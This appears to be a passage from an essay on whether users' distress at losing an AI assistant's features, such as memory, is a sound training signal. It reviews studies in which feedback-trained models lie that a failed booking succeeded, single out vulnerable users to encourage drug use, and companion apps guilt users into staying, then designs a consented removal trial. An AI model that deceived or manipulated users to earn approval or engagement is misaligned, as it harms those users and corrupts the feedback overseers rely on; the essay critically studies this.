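Making the system plan less far ahead would protect Bob, but it doesn't work in general. Clickbait, for example, attracts clicks immediately and erodes readers' trust in a website only later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either rewarded some unwanted influence or was so cautious that the system could often do nothing. Training on Ruth's reaction to a removal resembles their rule of judging everything by the preferences she ends up with. They consider this rule especially risky because it ignores any objections she had earlier.

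The worry has grown as assistants have become more personal. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts what users want towards its own objectives and then appears to serve their wishes.

### What models learn from approval

Experiments show that models trained on thumbs-up ratings can learn to manipulate the people who rate them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users over repeated rounds of KTO. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when told of the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the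 trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

In another task, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, and others rewarded it for sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while behaving properly with everyone else. Adding safety training had little effect. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

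Vulnerable users were easy to spot in the simulation because their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Real users give fewer clues in a single message, but an assistant with a memory collects them for months. If it were trained on reactions to loss, the most useful clue would be that a user has nobody else to turn to.

Evidence from real users is consistent with part of this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, such as Claude writing every message a user sends to her partner. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of rated conversations, users rated the moderate and severe cases more favourably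 than average. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, and one wrote that "it wasn't me". The high ratings don't prove that these users were manipulated, because they might also reflect a considered wish to hand over decisions.

Details of the signal that nobody chose also affect what a model learns. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot partly on the heart emojis that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the most heavily trained version received 28% more hearts. It was also more cheerful, scored 16% lower on helpfulness, and said "bye" in 2.8% of its messages, up from 0.7%. Users often leave a heart when they are finishing a conversation, so the model had learned to end conversations. Training on reactions to loss would instead favour conversations that users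 find hard to end.

### When users try to leave

Some companion apps already pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, repeating this 200 times on each of six popular apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, 59%. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, had no manipulative replies.

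The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 more messages. They stayed out of curiosity, and the researchers found no sign that they stayed for enjoyment. Other replies made people angry, which also led them to write more. About three quarters of those who kept writing after a manipulative reply repeated that they wanted to leave.

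Customers may not punish companies for this behaviour. In a further experiment, people said they would be much more likely to quit an app whose companion grabbed the user's arm or begged the user to stay. But the hint about one more thing, which had kept people longest, didn't make them significantly more likely to quit. The audit can't show whether the five companies wrote these replies deliberately or whether their models picked them up in training. Either way, a company that measures its app's success by how long people stay has a reason to keep the replies.

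Lawmakers have begun to respond. Ten of twelve US state laws on companion chatbots add obligations when the user is a minor, according to *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* from Tech Policy Press. These generally include measures against emotional manipulation and dependency. A bill from the Washington State Legislature covers chatbots that simulate distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to end a conversation or delete an account. According to the National Law Review, the state's rules on manipulative engagement protect minors, and the law doesn't cover systems used only for productivity or education. Ruth, an adult with a general-purpose assistant, would probably get little protection. It would also be hard to write a rule against an assistant that merely never suggests keeping a notebook.

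### Are reactions to loss worse than ratings?

Supporters of loss evidence can reply that these problems come from ratings and engagement, which companies already use. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to come back. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 rounds of improving a chatbot for engagement on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It reports higher engagement, better instruction-following and safeguards, so optimising for engagement needn't make everything else worse. However, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports a social media simulation in which a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that business goals such as retention add to the pressure to please users in the moment, while companies rarely measure longer-term outcomes.

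The reply is correct that using loss as evidence wouldn't introduce manipulation into an otherwise safe process. But there is evidence that distress at separation is a worse training target than ratings. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they made it act warm and eager for a relationship with some people and cool and formal with others.

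In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cool ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations, the researchers' measure of separation distress, was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions, and it rose faster over the month. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Yet the warm versions were no more helpful and didn't improve people's emotional or social health. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, the pattern that Robinson and Berridge describe in addiction.

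A developer who kept collecting ratings would therefore have seen the advantage of warmth shrink, even as it grew when measured by distress. The study also randomly gave some chatbots access to earlier conversations, which had little effect on most outcomes. So a memory like Ruth's doesn't seem to create much attachment by itself, at least within a month.

Dependence can also grow because people lose their alternatives. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI twice, about a year apart, and found that sustained companionship with AI predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 37% answered the second survey and the study had no random assignment, so this is weak evidence of causation. But if companions displace friends, each friend a user loses lowers L and makes the companion's removal hurt more.

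One clear advantage of removal over ratings is that it can show that people are better off without something. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, a random half for 14 days and the rest for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, which also saw other people in person more often. Some asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking an AI. The group's general mood did not change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and ratings of its answers would not have shown that some of these requests had replaced conversations with other people.

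Loss evidence may also be harder to fake. The lie about the ticket earns a good rating on the day, but a traveller turned away at the airport is unlikely to miss the assistant. How safe the evidence is depends largely on when a company collects it. Training on distress from the first hours rewards dependence most directly. Letting people choose after several weeks gives them time to find alternatives and judge whether they want back what they lost.

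### People with nothing to lose yet

People can't react to losing something they have never had. Suppose a company could drop some old colour themes and spend the money it saves on making its assistant work with screen readers. Dropping the themes would cost 1,000 users $5 of value each, while screen reader support would be worth $20 each to 10,000 blind people who can't use the assistant now. Loss evidence would include the $5,000 loss but not the $200,000 gain.

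The same is true of every improvement nobody has built. Comparisons work better here, because a developer can write a sample answer with the new feature and show it beside an ordinary one. As with the minority language, the company could also lend the screen-reader version to some blind people and later ask whether they want to keep it. People with adaptive preferences need such a trial most, but the company would owe participants an explanation if it took the version away.

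Loss evidence also favours whatever already exists, as when users protested any switch between the memory and the voice mode. The missed improvements can add up. Suppose a redesign would give users 15 points of benefit and take away 10. If they count losses double, they score it at 15 − 20 = −5 and reject it, although it would leave them 5 points better off. If the company turned down ten such redesigns, its users would miss out on 50 points.

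Carroll and colleagues' most cautious rule has a similar problem. It allows a system to influence people only if every set of preferences they might develop would favour the result over having no system. This protects Bob, but when those preferences conflict, the rule may allow the system only to do nothing. A company can reduce how much the status quo affects people's choices by letting them use both designs for a few weeks, in random order, before they decide.

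### Why richer users count for more

Money prices add another bias. In the earlier example, Ruth had $2,000 to spend and the memory added 0.01 to the logarithm of her income. If y is income and g is that addition, the least she would accept to give the memory up is:

WTA = y × (e^g − 1)

For Ruth, this is $20.10. For someone with $20,000 who benefits as much, it is $201. A system that adds up dollars therefore counts one user like him as much as ten like Ruth. If removing the memory would hurt five people with Ruth's income and removing the voice mode would hurt only him, the system would record a loss of $100.50 for the memory and $201 for the voice mode, so it would keep the voice mode.

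Asking people what they would pay doesn't help, because those amounts also rise in proportion to income, to $19.90 for one user and $199 for the other. The company could divide each amount by the user's income, which gives about 0.01 for both. But it would have to know everyone's income and assume that an extra dollar matters ten times less to someone with ten times the income. It could instead give every user 100 points to divide among the features. Everyone would then have equal influence, but somebody who hardly cares about any feature would count as much as somebody who depends on one.

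Payment can also affect who takes part in a removal. An offer of $40 a week attracts people who need the money, so poorer users may go without things to produce knowledge that benefits everyone, including the company.

### Taking things away to learn

A company that removes something to see how people react is experimenting on them, and accepting its terms of service is a poor form of consent. Users should know what they will lose and for how long, and be free to refuse or to stop early. Zhao and colleagues obtained informed consent and had approval from a university ethics board. They also invited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week. This is fair to those who refuse but, as in the Facebook trials, it leaves out the people who would find the loss hardest.

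Consent can also improve the evidence, because people who have agreed to a removal have less reason to be angry about it. But Ruth's consent doesn't cover her son, who would bear the worst of the risk and is too young to judge it, so the company should keep the allergy information active throughout any trial. The trial then can't measure what may be the most valuable part of the memory. To assess that part, the company can instead show Ruth recipes written without the allergy information, or simulate the consequences as in RLHS, and ask her to judge the results.

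Making a change reversible also doesn't prevent all harm. The company can pause the memory without deleting anything and restore it later, but Ruth will still have lost an evening to explaining her coursework again. With a companion app, even a pause could be cruel to someone in a crisis.

### A trial of the assistant's memory

Suppose the company has tried side-by-side answers and questions about prices, and still can't decide whether the memory is worth its cost. It invites people who have used the feature for at least three months and explains that it will pause the memory for either one day or four weeks. The assistant will still use information about allergies and other safety concerns. Everyone gets a copy of what the assistant has stored, can turn the memory back on at any time, and receives the same payment regardless.

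A computer randomly assigns people to lose the memory for four weeks or, in the control group, only on the last day. Before the pause and twice a week during it, both groups report how well the assistant helped them, how often they had to repeat themselves, and how they felt. The company also counts how often they paste in notes.

On the last day, when neither group has the memory, each person chooses between having it for the next four weeks and receiving a sum drawn at random from $5, $15 and $30. Neither option is preselected, and everyone gets what they choose. The company asks them why they chose it. Anyone who takes the money can have the memory back afterwards. Three months later, the company asks both groups the same questions again.

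At the same time, the company randomly gives some new subscribers the memory and starts others without it. These people lose nothing, and comparing the two groups shows what the memory is worth to someone who hasn't come to depend on it.

| Part of the trial | Confusion it rules out or reduces |
|---|---|
| Consent and a full explanation | Anger at the company mistaken for attachment to the memory |
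| Random assignment and a control group | Effects of exams, holidays or a new model mistaken for effects of the pause |
| Reports before the pause | Differences that already existed between the groups |
| Repeated reports during it | The first shock mistaken for a lasting loss |
| The same choice for both groups, with nothing preselected | Inertia mistaken for a preference |
| Keeping people who stop early in their original group | A loss that looks small because those who minded most have left |
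| New subscribers with and without the memory | Dependence mistaken for benefit |
| Reasons and a later follow-up | Habit mistaken for need |

Suppose people rate the assistant's help out of 10, with these average results:

| Invented results | Before | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory paused | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| Memory kept | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| New subscribers with memory | – | 6.7 | 7.2 |
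| New subscribers without it | – | 6.6 | 6.8 |

The pause lowered ratings by 2.2 points in the first week and 1.0 in the fourth. Without the control group, the company would have put the fourth-week effect at 0.7, because an unrelated update was improving the assistant for everyone. Among new subscribers, the memory raised ratings by 0.4 points by the fourth week. The other 0.6 points of the established users' loss could reflect dependence or the greater usefulness of a memory that has had months to fill up. People's reasons and the follow-up would help to tell these apart.

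The trial would need many people. Zhao and colleagues planned for an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but loneliness changed by only 0.10, even though participants lost every AI assistant. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 in a simple comparison of two groups, the company would need about 1,570 people to finish in each. If a fifth dropped out, it would have to recruit more than 3,900 in total, though repeated reports from each person could reduce that number. Paying both groups equally should help keep them comparable. In the ChatGPT study, 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the 14-day group, which could earn a much larger bonus.

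At the end, Ruth turns down $15 and takes the memory back. She says she is tired of describing her bookkeeping course in every chat, and that her allergy should be a permanent setting whatever happens to the rest of the memory. The company can act on both points without using her distress as a reward, and it should keep the results out of the assistant's training. Even then, if it ran the same trial on every new version and always released the one people missed most, the company itself would be selecting for dependence. It can avoid this by giving more weight to new subscribers' results and to people's choices after four weeks without the memory than to how upset they were in the first week.
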